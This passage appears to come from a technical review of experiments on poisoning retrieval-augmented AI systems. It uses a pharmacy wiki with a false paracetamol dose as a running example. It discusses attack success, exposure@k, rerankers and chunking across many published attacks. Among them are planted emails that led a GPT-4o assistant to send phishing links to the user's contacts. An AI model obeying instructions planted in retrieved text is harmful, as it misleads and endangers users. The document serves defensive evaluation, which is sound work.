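The researchers attribute the weak result with one text to poor retrieval because F1 was below 30%, but an F1 in that range doesn't necessarily indicate poor retrieval. If the attacker plants one text and the retriever returns five passages, precision can't exceed one in five and F1 can't exceed 33%. An F1 just below 30% would mean that the planted text reached the context for nearly 90% of questions. The model may well have seen the text most of the time and ignored it, which would make this a result about conditional risk.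 F1 in a poisoning paper is hard to interpret without knowing how many texts the attacker planted.

An attacker can also spread a false claim over several documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each claim between two texts, neither of which states it, so the model has to combine them. The retriever returned ten passages, so at least eight were not planted. Both planted texts were among the ten for every question on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for 95% of questions on MS-MARCO. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS-MARCO, compared with 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3% for PoisonedRAG with two texts.

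Those success rates for InceptionRAG assume an attacker who may query the system up to 25 times per question, adjusting the planted texts until the false answer appears. Without retries, the success rates were 50.0%, 65.0% and 22.0%, which is worse than PoisonedRAG on two of the three datasets. The 88% is the share of questions for which an attacker with access to the live system can find a version that works. That is a fair measure of an adaptive attacker, and most successes needed only a few queries. It doesn't measure the chance that a given pair of planted texts will mislead the next customer, who may word the question differently.

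In InceptionRAG, increasing the copies of one of the attack's two texts from one to five raised the success rate on MS-MARCO from 84% to 97%. On the other two datasets, the rate was already above 90% with one copy of each text, so it had little room to rise.

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread the claim more thinly, planting five documents per question. Each was a paragraph of about 120 words, of which only about 19 to 29 served the attack. They tested all 108 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three context sizes (2, 3 or 5 passages), three arrangements of databases and two models on 100 matched pairs of questions. They then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average, holding the others constant.

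Going from two retrieved passages to five raised exposure by 14 percentage points and success by about 8. The larger context both makes exposure more likely and lets more fragments arrive together, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test conditional risk. The database results are easier to interpret. Adding a second, clean database lowered success by 8.4 points. Poisoning the second database as well raised success by 11.0 points from that lower level, leaving it 2.6 points higher than with one poisoned database alone. The second database was a copy of the first, so the protection came from repeating the same clean passages. Independent sources might protect better, but this experiment didn't test them.

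### When the top-ranked attack is the weakest

The mismatch between rank and success in *ToxicRAG* emerged from a comparison of five attacks, each limited to one planted text per target question, with five passages in the context. The researchers' own attack presents the false answer as a recent update to accepted knowledge, and AuthChain, an earlier attack, supports it with a chain of apparent evidence. These are the results on Natural Questions with Meta's Llama 3 8B:

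| Attack | Poison ranked first | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90% | 32% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85% | 47% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74% | 73% |
| AuthChain | 65% | 83% |
| ToxicRAG | 47% | 88% |

Some poison reached the context for every question under all five attacks, so the differences in success presumably come from what the passages contained. The trade-off between getting retrieved and changing the model's answer is clearer on MS-MARCO, where exposure varied. PoisonedRAG had an exposure of 88% and a success rate of 37%, which gives a conditional risk of about 42% if attacks can succeed only on exposed questions. On the same assumption, ToxicRAG's exposure of 66% and success rate of 62% give a conditional risk of about 94%. A passage that closely copies the question ranks well but may do little to change the model's answer. The planted texts also differed in length, so part of ToxicRAG's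 advantage may come from its longer passages.

The retrieval figures need careful interpretation. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was poison. Five passages drawn at random from it would include at least one poisoned passage about 95% of the time. The retrieval measures also count any planted text as a hit, even one written for a different question, so a "poison ranked first" result may refer to a false claim about something else.

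The researchers warn that each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, without confidence intervals, and that the different attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. One of their tables gives 88% and another 71% for nominally the same test of ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, with the same model, retriever and context size. Two runs of this size would usually differ by no more than about 11 points through sampling error alone, so something else probably changed between them. ToxicRAG's 5-point lead over AuthChain could easily disappear in a second run. The 56-point gap between ToxicRAG and PoisonedRAG is too large to dismiss in this way, and it shows that the best-ranked attack need not be the most successful.

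Comparing passages by rank doesn't isolate the effect of position, either. The retriever chose the order in all these experiments, so passages in first place also differed in content from those in fifth. The CorruptRAG experiments come closest to testing position, but they changed the order within a passage. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the two halves of the planted text, success for one variant fell from 97% to 78%, with retrieval unchanged at 98%. To learn whether a passage's place in the context matters, the pharmacy's engineers would have to move the same false chunk through all five places by hand.

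### Models and prompts

Which model is easiest to mislead depends on the attack. With one PoisonedRAG text on Natural Questions, GPT-4o gave the false answer 52% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 69%. InceptionRAG showed the reverse, succeeding 88.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% on the much smaller Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller models often fail to connect the two planted texts, and that better reasoning therefore makes a model more vulnerable to this attack. In the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoning much better than the other models tested, especially when the attacker wanted a specific false answer.

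How often a model declines to answer matters too. Pereira and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined about 6 percentage points less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and gave the attacker's answer about 9 points more often. Most of the models in these experiments now have newer successors, so the absolute rates may not apply to whatever model the pharmacy would buy today.

Changes to the prompt seem to work better against instructions than against false claims. In the CorruptRAG experiments, a warning intended to stop prompt injection reduced the success rate of planted commands from 78% to 63%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 92 to 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference with InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the model works through the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of planted commands from 94% to 41%, but that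 of PoisonedRAG only from 62% to 57%. A false claim in a planted passage looks like the information the model is supposed to use, so a general warning gives the model little basis for rejecting it.

### Choosing a model with a conditional test

These experiments work well for comparing models or prompts, provided that the contexts resemble those the system will receive in use. Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two models. Model A repeats the false dose 20% of the time when one of five chunks is poisoned and 95% of the time when all five are. For model B, the rates are 40% and 70%. A test in the style of PoisonedRAG, with all five chunks poisoned, favours B. But if an attacker can realistically get only one chunk past the wiki's moderators, A is the better choice. The engineers should test several numbers of poisoned chunks, alongside the honest passages that the system would retrieve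 from their own corpus.

A result measured when the model is sure to see the poison can also serve as a worst case, but only for the attack tested. If a model repeats the false dose on 69% of questions under that condition, retrieving the same poison more often can't raise the rate on the same questions and contexts. An attacker who writes a better passage can still raise it. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate for single-text PoisonedRAG rose from 69% to 97% when the researchers changed what the planted text contained, although exposure hardly changed.

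None of these rates measures how often poisoning would succeed in a deployed system. The experimenters chose the questions, planted poison for every one of them and, in most cases, wrote it so that the retriever was almost certain to return it. The pharmacy's engineers can't estimate how often poison would reach the model in their own system from an experiment in which it almost always does.

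## Experiments that measure only whether the poison is retrieved

The pharmacy's engineers can estimate how often the false wiki chunk would reach the model without running the model. They can add the page to a copy of the corpus, run a few hundred questions through the retriever and check whether the chunk appears in the results. This estimates exposure, the factor that fixed-context tests leave out. The experiment takes little enough compute to repeat for thousands of questions and several retrievers, and nobody has to judge whether an answer repeats a false claim.

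### Exposure at k

Exposure at k, often written exposure@k, is the share of queries for which at least one poisoned passage is among the top k results. For a set of test queries Q,

$$\text{Exposure@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the top } k \text{ for } q \text{ contains a poisoned passage}\bigr],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A passage in seventh place counts at k = 10 but not at k = 5, so exposure cannot fall as k grows. Published studies use values from 2 to 20 and more, so a reader has to check k before comparing their results. If a reranker follows the retriever, exposure among the retrieved candidates is only an upper limit on exposure in the context. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* found that many attacks weakened substantially at the reranking stage.

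Some papers, including *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), call this quantity the attack success rate. The second reports rates of up to 99.5% from experiments in which no model generated an answer.

Exposure also doesn't measure dose, unlike the recall of planted passages, which *ProGRank* (2026) reports as the "Poison Recall Rate". Exposure can stay at its maximum while the dose grows. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, all 225 attacked answers cited the planted passage when there was only one. With five, the poisoned share of the cited references rose from about 22% to 42%.

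### Competition from clean documents

Many tests of planted instructions begin with the instruction already in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve it. They used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks. The collections covered subjects from financial questions to scientific abstracts and held up to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they inserted one document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. Its payload, the part meant to affect the model, was an instruction to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked.

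The payload alone never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. Optimising the document for retrieval raised average exposure to 94%. Exposure was at least 97% on eight collections, 88% on TREC-COVID (papers about the coronavirus), 78% on ArguAna (arguments and counterarguments) and 74% on MS MARCO. On average, the deployment-level risk would therefore have been close to the conditional risk if the attacker optimised the document, but about zero if the attacker inserted only the payload, however high the conditional risk.

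To explain the differences between collections, Chang and colleagues define the corpus competition level. It is the similarity between the query and the clean document ranked k-th before any poisoning:

$$c_k(q) = \mathrm{Sim}(q, D_{(k)}).$$

A single planted document p enters the top k exactly when Sim(q, p) is greater than the competition level c_k(q). On MS MARCO, the average competition level was 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 for queries where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the average was about 0.64, and the attack never failed.

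By definition, a higher competition level makes a document of given similarity harder to retrieve. The experiment shows that the levels vary enough between queries to affect the outcome, even against a strong attack. Collection size predicted exposure poorly. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, had an exposure of 99.8%, about the same as the smallest collections.

Size should still matter within a single corpus, since adding clean documents can never lower c_k(q). *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) provides evidence for this from a distant field. It studies a system that looks up protein records similar to a written request. Poisoned records reached the top 16 more often when the researchers removed genuine records from the corpus of 712,248. When requests followed the benchmark's standard template and had very close genuine matches,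 targeted poison reached the top 16 in 58% of cases. This rose to 97% when requests were freely worded and the genuine matches were weaker. Poisoned records with unrelated descriptions reached the top 16 for none of 100 requests, which agrees with the rate of zero that Chang and colleagues found.

Competition levels from different embedding models are not comparable. In their medical study, Xian and colleagues calculated the angle between exam questions and the five closest textbook passages. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the average angle was around 70°, a cosine similarity of about 0.34. With MedCPT, which was trained on biomedical text, the average was between 41° and 53°, a similarity of roughly 0.60 to 0.75. Xian and colleagues argue that even the best clean passages are often not very close to the question, so a planted passage can rank above them.

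The pharmacy's engineers could calculate c_k(q) for a sample of real questions without writing any poisoned pages. A planted page would be retrieved most easily for the questions with the lowest c_k(q), perhaps those about rarely used medicines.

### How much of the question the attacker knows

In that experiment, the attacker optimised the documents for queries whose exact wording they knew. Someone editing the pharmacy's wiki has to guess whether customers will ask "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" or "max dose acetaminophen adult".

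Researchers at Google and Fortinet varied this knowledge directly in *Reliability Stress Testing*. They used two BEIR collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts, with claims as queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents), and set k to 10. The main retrievers were BM25, an older semantic method called latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid of the two. The attacker planted five documents per query. Each contained an unrelated instruction and either all of the query, a few of its words, or none of them.

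The cleanest results come from 162 long SciFact queries, each with at least eight usable words (those that are not very short or very common). Under the hybrid retriever, two words picked at random from the query, about a fifth of the usable words, gave an exposure of 39.5%. Four words, about two fifths, gave 89.5%. An attacker who guesses the main words of a question may therefore do nearly as well as one who knows the exact question.

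On NFCorpus, two random words gave a much higher exposure, 84.8%, mostly because its queries are short and so easy to guess. They average only 2.5 usable words, and for 57.6% of them two words were the whole query.

If the attacker knows the meaning of the question but not its wording, exposure falls only a little. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the queries, exposure dropped by less than 10 percentage points on most collections. In Xian and colleagues' medical study, the top-2 rate stayed at about 80% in most cases after GPT-4 reworded the questions.

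An attacker who knows only the general kind of question is in a much weaker position. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* planted 10 or 50 documents in collections of millions, fitting them to one set of queries and testing them on others from the same dataset. Exposure at 20 depended almost entirely on the retriever. With 50 documents, it was between 89% and 99.5% for Contriever, at most 11% for a large Qwen3 model, and zero for GTE-Qwen2. The paper attributes Contriever's weakness to its dot-product scoring, which favours documents with unusually long vectors. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work, including PoisonedRAG, widely used Contriever, so the high exposure rates it reported may not carry over to newer retrievers.

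Those documents also depended on full access to the retriever. When the researchers tested them on a different retriever, exposure was below 1% for every pair of retrievers they tried. Chang and colleagues, whose documents targeted known queries, had more success with transfer. Their results on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, varied widely between pairs of models, and documents fitted to OpenAI's embedding model had an average exposure of 74% across the models tested.

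In the most extreme case, the attacker knows almost nothing about the queries and targets all of them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tests this case with 100 planted documents. Keyword-stuffed documents never reached the top 100. An older poisoning method put one in the top 10 for fewer than 6% of queries, and the paper's own attack did better.

### One target or many

Most of the results in *Reliability Stress Testing* come from isolated tests, where the corpus contains poison for one query at a time. The paper also reports a multi-target test, where the corpus contains five planted documents for every query at once (1,500 in total for SciFact and 1,615 for NFCorpus). In that test, poison written for one query could also be retrieved for another.

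Target exposure, which counts only poison written for the query in question, must therefore be distinguished from exposure to any poison. For LSA on NFCorpus, target exposure barely changed, from 82.4% in the isolated test to 80.5% in the multi-target test. Exposure to any poison rose from 82.4% to 96.6%, and the average number of poisoned documents in the top ten doubled from 3.6 to 7.2.

The right figure to use depends on the attacker's aim. A false dose for ibuprofen will probably not change the answer to a question about paracetamol, so target exposure is the better measure for false claims. An instruction to send every customer to a certain website can work whenever a document containing it reaches the context, whatever the question.

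Target exposure for BM25 on NFCorpus rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in the multi-target test. This is puzzling because adding documents for other queries to a fixed ranking can push a target's documents down but not up. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the word statistics that BM25 used.

The researchers also recorded whether the top ten still contained a document that the benchmark's judges had marked as relevant, which they call evidence. Each query then falls into one of four states. These are the shares for the hybrid retriever in the isolated test, when the attacker knew the full query:

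| State of the top ten | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and poison | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Evidence, no poison | 0% | 0.6% |
| Poison, no evidence | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.4% |

Exposure on SciFact is 100%, but the model would see very different contexts. In the fixed-context experiments, correct passages sharply reduced the success of some attacks, so conditional risk is probably higher when poison appears without them. An engineer who records only exposure can't tell how often that happens.

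Most of the missing evidence was already missing before the attack. The hybrid retriever had found evidence for 66.3% of SciFact queries, so about 34% had none to displace. The planted documents pushed it out for about a further 12% of queries. Improving ordinary retrieval might therefore reduce the damage from poisoning even if exposure stayed at 100%. The judges had not assessed every document, so the true share of queries with evidence may be higher.

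### Why the poisoned share of a corpus is a poor measure

In the isolated test, five planted documents made up 0.10% of the SciFact corpus, and exposure for the query they targeted was 100%. If a retriever picked ten documents at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be about 1%. But, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the researchers had written the planted documents for that query, so few clean ones could outrank them. On FEVER, Chang and colleagues reached 99.8% exposure with a single planted document among 5.4 million.

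A large share of poison can also produce few successful attacks. In *RAGuard* (2026), poison made up 10% or 20% of the corpus, yet the attack success rate on Natural Questions with an ordinary dense retriever was 10.1% at the lower share and 2.9% at the higher one. *RAGuard* attributes the apparent fall to the small number of queries open to attack, between 33 and 190 depending on the condition. Even so, the poisoned share was at least a hundred times that of the SciFact test, and the attack success rate was far below that test's exposure rate. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but a system can't give an answer because of poison it never retrieved, unless the poison has displaced something useful.

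*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that, with k fixed, more poison elsewhere in the corpus need not change what the system retrieves. An auditor who finds that 0.1% of the pharmacy's documents are suspicious has therefore learned little about risk. The auditor would learn more from knowing which questions those documents match, how many match each question, and how often customers ask it. If exposure is 100% on one of SciFact's 300 queries and zero on the rest, the average over all queries is about 0.3%.

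### When repeating the query is enough

The two main studies seem to disagree about how hard it is to get a poisoned document retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing*, a document that repeated the query reached the top ten for every SciFact query, under all three main retrievers and under BGE-small, a modern dense model. With the hybrid retriever, one planted document per query was enough. Chang and colleagues found the same tactic much less reliable than optimised text, with an exposure of only about 20% on ArguAna.

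The payload partly explains the retrieval rates, because a false answer to a question is naturally close to that question. When Chang and colleagues replaced the off-topic instruction with false claims, the claims reached the top five for 56% of queries on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA, without the query or any optimisation. Under the same conditions, the instruction's rate was 0% on all three collections. Adding the query raised the rates for false claims to 97% or higher. However, the researchers used Contriever for the false claims and a different default model for the instruction, so this gap between the payloads may not be due to the payload alone.

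Their tests on an email assistant come closer to isolating the effect of the payload. They planted one email per question, repeated the question in it and changed only the instruction that followed. Emails with three of the instructions reached the top five every time. Emails with the fourth, which was meant to make the assistant copy the text into its own emails, reached the top five 56% of the time in one set of runs and 63% in another. The assistant often reworded the user's question before searching, which weakened the match with the copied question. These figures come from only ten questions, each tested five times.

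But the payload can't be the whole explanation. The instructions in *Reliability Stress Testing* were also off-topic, yet adding them to the repeated query left exposure under BGE-small at 100% on SciFact and lowered it only from 100% to 98.8% on NFCorpus.

The choice of corpus probably also matters. SciFact and NFCorpus were the easiest to attack of the 11 collections that Chang and colleagues tested. When the attacker had very little room for optimised text, exposure was still 94% on NFCorpus and 78% on SciFact, compared with 46% or less on the other nine. A study that uses only SciFact and NFCorpus will therefore tend to find that simple tactics work.

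ArguAna is also unusual because its queries are whole arguments, averaging 193 words. Chang and colleagues compared the two tactics at equal lengths of added text, up to about 15 tokens (words or parts of words). If they shortened the repeated query to fit, the planted document contained less than a tenth of the average ArguAna query, and the 20% applies to an attacker who knows only part of the query.

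Whether an attack works depends on the retriever. Under BM25, repeating the query gets a poisoned document retrieved almost regardless of the payload. LSA and the hybrid were more sensitive to the rest of the text, especially on NFCorpus. Text optimised for one embedding model may instead do poorly under BM25. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple mixture of BM25 and dense retrieval blocked every attack optimised against the dense retriever. But repeating the query did get through a hybrid in *Reliability Stress Testing*, so hybrid retrieval is not safe in general. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their attack against hybrid retrieval or reranking.

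Measuring how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement would require varying payload, corpus and retriever in one experiment. Xian and colleagues came closest, testing 225 combinations of three medical corpora, three dense retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information. Each planted document was a question followed by the information, which ranged from invented patient details to answers to unrelated trivia questions. A trial succeeded if the planted document ranked in the top two, a stricter test than k = 5 or 10.

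Success rates ranged from 58% to 100% and varied most consistently with the set of questions. With Contriever, in all three corpora, the planted document reached the top two for 99 to 100% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but for only 58 to 64% of those from BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions. Xian and colleagues suggest that the payload affects the document's meaning less when the question is long.

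They also conclude that the kind of planted information hardly matters. The results for Contriever and MedCPT support this, but those for SPECTER, a retriever trained on scientific papers, support it less. With SPECTER, the success rate for the same questions on one corpus ranged from 69% to 93% depending on the planted information. Results were similar across the corpora, which held between 126,000 and 2 million documents. However, some rows for the two larger corpora are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for different collections, so the comparison between corpora deserves less weight.

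These results suggest that the pharmacy should assume its system will usually retrieve a page that repeats a common question and answers it falsely, but usually not a page that contains an unrelated instruction and isn't written to match any question.

### High exposure without a confirmed hijack

These rates don't measure what a model would do with the poison. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested that on a small scale after a retrieval experiment. It shares three authors with *Reliability Stress Testing* and also uses SciFact, so the two papers are not fully independent.

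The researchers built four types of web page for each of 300 queries, each containing an instruction for the model. Three types matched the query in the title, the opening or hidden fields, and the fourth copied most of a relevant abstract. Across all four, exposure at 10 was 94.1% for BM25, 91.6% for a hybrid and 84.5% for LSA. The copied abstracts had the lowest exposure, at 59 to 76%, perhaps because they competed with similar genuine abstracts.

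Zhou and colleagues also tested a filter that withholds suspicious pages before they reach the model and replaces them with the next results in the ranking. The filter cut exposure to between 13.8% and 15.8% while withholding about 0.6% of clean results. The attacker did not adapt the pages to the filter, so these figures may not hold for an attacker who does.

For the follow-up, the researchers selected 104 cases in which the planted page had reached the top five without the filter, so exposure was 100% by design. They gave the retrieved text to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that marked the text as untrusted. They confirmed no hijacks (answers that carried out the planted instruction) in any of the four combinations. Four answers in each combination remained unresolved, but even if all of them were hijacks, the rate would be below 4%.

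This is a low conditional risk for one set-up. The models saw at most 450 characters from each source and had to reply with a verdict on a scientific claim and a short explanation, which left little room for another task. They were also weak at this task, getting 38 to 52% of verdicts right on clean contexts. Two planned human reviewers were unavailable, and the researchers settled on their automatic test for hijacking only after seeing preliminary labels. They conclude that the follow-up cannot show whether the filter reduces successful attacks, because there were no confirmed successes.

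An attack's success can vary widely even when the poison is retrieved equally often. Chang and colleagues tested an email assistant that used GPT-4o, with planted emails that repeated the question and carried one of two instructions. The planted email reached the top five every time with either instruction. The assistant obeyed the instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 99% of trials, and the instruction to run a malicious program in 2%.

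## Whole-pipeline experiments

An end-to-end test takes more work than a retrieval test because researchers have to run the reranker and the model on every query and then judge the answers. But it measures end-to-end risk directly, and if researchers also record what happens at each stage, they can see where an attack fails.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Yin and colleagues tested seven published product-promotion attacks, each in two ways. In the frozen-context runs, they kept the pre-attack list of retrieved products and replaced one product with its attacked version. In the end-to-end runs, they put the attacked description into the corpus, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline. The corpus came from Amazon's product search, and one model, Qwen3-8B, both reranked the products and wrote the recommendations. They used 200 queries for each of two retrievers, BM25 and a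 dense one.

Three yes-or-no indicators track the attacked product through the system:

- Retrieval survival is 1 if the retriever returns the product among the ten candidates for the reranker.
- Reranking exposure is 1 if the reranker places it among the five products that go to the model. This is exposure as it appears in the formula for R.
- Generation success is 1 if the product's title appears among the model's three recommendations.

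Each indicator can be 1 only if the previous one is 1, so dividing generation success by reranking exposure gives the conditional risk. The table gives the BM25 results for four of the attacks, on products that ranked tenth before the attack. Instruction override adds the same block of commands to every description. In the other three, a language model writes the added text and revises it based on the system's responses.

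| Attack | Retrieval survival, end to end | Exposure, frozen → end to end | Success, frozen → end to end | Success given exposure, frozen → end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 50.5% | 65.0% → 15.5% | 41.0% → 12.0% | 63% → 77% |
| CORE-review | 89.5% | 63.0% → 61.0% | 51.5% → 46.5% | 82% → 76% |
| CORE-reason | 91.0% | 60.0% → 62.5% | 44.5% → 48.0% | 74% → 77% |
| TAP | 89.5% | 59.5% → 40.5% | 57.0% → 39.5% | 96% → 98% |

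The frozen runs fixed the retrieved list but still used the reranker, so exposure was around 60% rather than 100%. The 41.0% success rate for instruction override must therefore be divided by its exposure of 65.0% to get the conditional risk, which is 63%. In the full pipeline, the same calculation (12.0/15.5) gives 77%. The attack succeeded less often in the full pipeline because the product reached the model about a quarter as often, and there is no sign that the model had become harder to mislead. The apparent rise in conditional risk from 63% to 77% may be chance, since the 77% is based on only 31 exposed products, 24 of which the model recommended.

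Instruction override lost exposure at two stages. The retriever dropped about half of the attacked products, which Yin and colleagues attributed to the block of commands diluting the text that matched the query. Of the 101 products that remained, the reranker kept 31 (31%), compared with 65% in the frozen runs.

Position may explain part of this second loss. In a separate test, the researchers moved the same attacked product between sixth and tenth place in a fixed list of ten. When they used instruction override on products originally ranked tenth, the reranker put the product in its top three 66% of the time from tenth place and 31% from sixth. The frozen runs always left these products in tenth place, where the reranker was easiest to influence, whereas a working retriever can put them anywhere in the list. The model that writes the recommendations had the opposite bias, and every attack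 succeeded more often when the product came earlier in that model's input. For example, CORE-review on products originally ranked sixth succeeded 65% of the time from sixth place and 51% from tenth.

CORE-reason was the only attack that did better end to end than with a frozen context. Its text tends to repeat the user's query, which improves the product's match with that query. With BM25 the gain was only 3.5 percentage points, or seven queries out of 200, which would be weak evidence alone, but success also rose in the other three conditions. With the dense retriever it rose from 54.5% to 59.0%. For products that had ranked sixth, it rose from 57.0% to 63.5% with BM25 and from 55.0% to 75.5% with the dense retriever. In that last condition, the average over all seven attacks was also higher end to end (34.1%) than with a frozen context (31.4%). A frozen-context test can therefore underestimate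 an attack's success as well as overestimate it.

The remaining three attacks are gradient-based, which means the attacker uses the model's internal calculations to choose the added text. Yin and colleagues report that these attacks "collapse" in the full pipeline, to below 2% on average across the two retrievers. However, the attacks had reached only 0.5 to 2.5% on products ranked tenth with the context frozen. The rates were still between 1.0% and 2.2% when the researchers also left out the reranker and gave the model the list directly, with the product in tenth place. Because the attacks were weak in this setting from the start, the experiment can't show whether retrieval and reranking would stop a gradient-based attack that works.

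The design also lets the researchers attribute every success to the edit. Without an attack, a product in sixth or tenth place never reaches the model, so the clean baseline is practically zero.

The experiment's setup also limits how far its results apply to other systems. All the targets already ranked sixth or tenth for the query, an advantage that a newly created page wouldn't have. The pharmacy's wiki page on paracetamol would have a similar advantage, since it answered dose questions before anyone edited it. The experiment used one model family and one collection of products, described only by titles and bullet points. Real shops also use ratings and sales figures, which an attacker can't easily forge. The researchers chose queries to balance the relevance of the targets, not to match what shoppers ask, so the results measure end-to-end risk on a test set, not deployment-level risk.

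### An attack built for the pipeline

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports much larger drops in attack success. The researchers first tested attacks on a system with only a retriever and a model, then on one that also divided documents into chunks and reranked them. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 88.20% to 13.25%. The rates for two later attacks fell from 90.17% to 15.13% and from 94.33% to 32.16%. Success rates fell by similar amounts on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and with five other models.

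The same paper presents an attack designed for the full pipeline. It produces text that suits both the retriever and the reranker and still makes sense after the system cuts it into chunks. The attack succeeded 92.81% of the time in the simple system and 92.19% in the full pipeline. A version designed only to be retrieved succeeded 14.2% of the time in the full pipeline, about the same as PoisonedRAG, so the full attack's higher success rate there seems to come from preparing the text for the later stages.

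An engineer who had tested the full pipeline with PoisonedRAG alone might have reported an end-to-end risk of 13% and concluded that chunking and reranking solve most of the problem. But an attack that fails puts no limit on attacks that nobody has tried. If R(a) is the end-to-end risk from attack a, then

$$\max_a R(a) \;\ge\; R(a_{\text{tested}}).$$

Any test gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. Testing more attacks can only raise that bound. An upper bound requires a proof like RobustRAG's, which holds only under certain conditions.

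The figure for the old attack is still useful for a forecast, because not every attacker will adapt. Suppose nine out of ten people who poison the pharmacy's corpus copy a published method that works 13.25% of the time, and the tenth uses one that works 92.19% of the time. The expected end-to-end risk is 0.9 × 13.25% + 0.1 × 92.19%, or about 21%. If half of them adapt, it is about 53%. The forecast depends mostly on the share of attackers who adapt, which no laboratory experiment can measure.

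Adapting the attack required some knowledge in this case. The attacker did not know the exact chunk settings, but had open models of the same general type as the system's own and used them to predict how the system would rank a passage. The adapted attack's success still depended on the chunk settings. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, its success rate was 89% to 94% for 512-character chunks, depending on the retriever and reranker, and 80% to 85% for 128-character chunks. The rate fell further, to between 70% and 74%, when the system used late chunking, which computes the vectors from the whole document before dividing it, so that each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text.

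The size of the fall from 88.20% to 13.25% is less certain than the two decimal places imply. In the simple system, 32.60% of GPT-4o's answers under PoisonedRAG contained the correct answer, and 88.20% counted as successful attacks. Those figures add up to 120.80%, so at least a fifth of the answers contained the correct answer and still counted as successful attacks. At most 67.40% gave the false answer without the correct one.

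The lower figure has a different problem, which is that the attack barely changed accuracy. With Qwen3-Max, the full pipeline answered 58.15% of questions correctly without an attack and 58.07% with PoisonedRAG documents in the corpus, yet the attack's success rate was 12.33%. Most of those successes were probably on questions the system already got wrong, and some may have been ordinary errors that happened to match the attacker's answer. The paper doesn't report how often the system gave the attacker's answer without an attack, so readers can't tell how many successes the attack caused. It also doesn't state how many documents the attacker planted, how many passages the retriever returned or how many queries the researchers used.

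### Does a reranker help the attacker or the defender?

The two studies' results on reranking seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues isolated its effect by giving the model the same ten products with and without reranking, with the attacked product initially in tenth place. Reordering the ten raised the attack's average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points, leaving the attacker with a net gain. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, however, a pipeline with a reranker removed most of the older attacks' success.

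One difference between the studies is the type of reranker. In the shopping assistant, a language model reads all ten products and writes out a new order. Because it can follow instructions, a command inside a product description can influence the order directly. The other study used cross-encoders, models trained to read a query and one passage together and return a relevance score. They aren't trained to carry out instructions, so a command is less likely to affect the score. Text written to score well can still get past a cross-encoder, as the adapted attack showed.

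The starting positions also differed. The attacked product began in last place, so reordering could only move it up or leave it there. PoisonedRAG's texts must have ranked well in the simple system to reach a success rate of 88%, so almost any reordering could only move them down. The two experiments might therefore have found opposite effects even with the same reranker.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* added chunking and reranking together in its main comparison, so the figures before and after don't show how much of the fall to 13.25% was due to reranking.

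*Confundo*, which presents another attack designed for practical systems, reports that adding a cross-encoder reranker to a system that already divided documents into chunks had "limited impact". The paper's own attack succeeded on 78% of questions with the reranker, compared with 88% in the main test. AuthChain, the strongest of the earlier attacks tested, succeeded on 55%, compared with 54%. The paper attributes this to passage order making little difference to the answer. That explanation fits a reranker that only reorders the passages the model will receive, but one that receives ten candidates and discards five can also remove the poison from the context.

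The same reranker affected the attacks differently. In the shopping assistant, instruction override lost only 0.5 points when the reranker passed on five products instead of all ten, because the attack reliably got its product into the top five. TAP lost 17.0 points, which left it 5.8 points below its result with no reranker, because the reranker often ranked TAP's products sixth to tenth.

Separating the causes would require testing both types of reranker on both types of text with the same chunking, which none of these three studies did. The pharmacy's engineers could do this on a small scale by running the same poisoned pages with the reranker on and off, and recording both exposure and the answers. For false claims like the one in the wiki example, the evidence on cross-encoders is more relevant than the evidence on language models that rank a list of products. The effects found for cross-encoders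 range from small to very large.

### How chunk length changes the result

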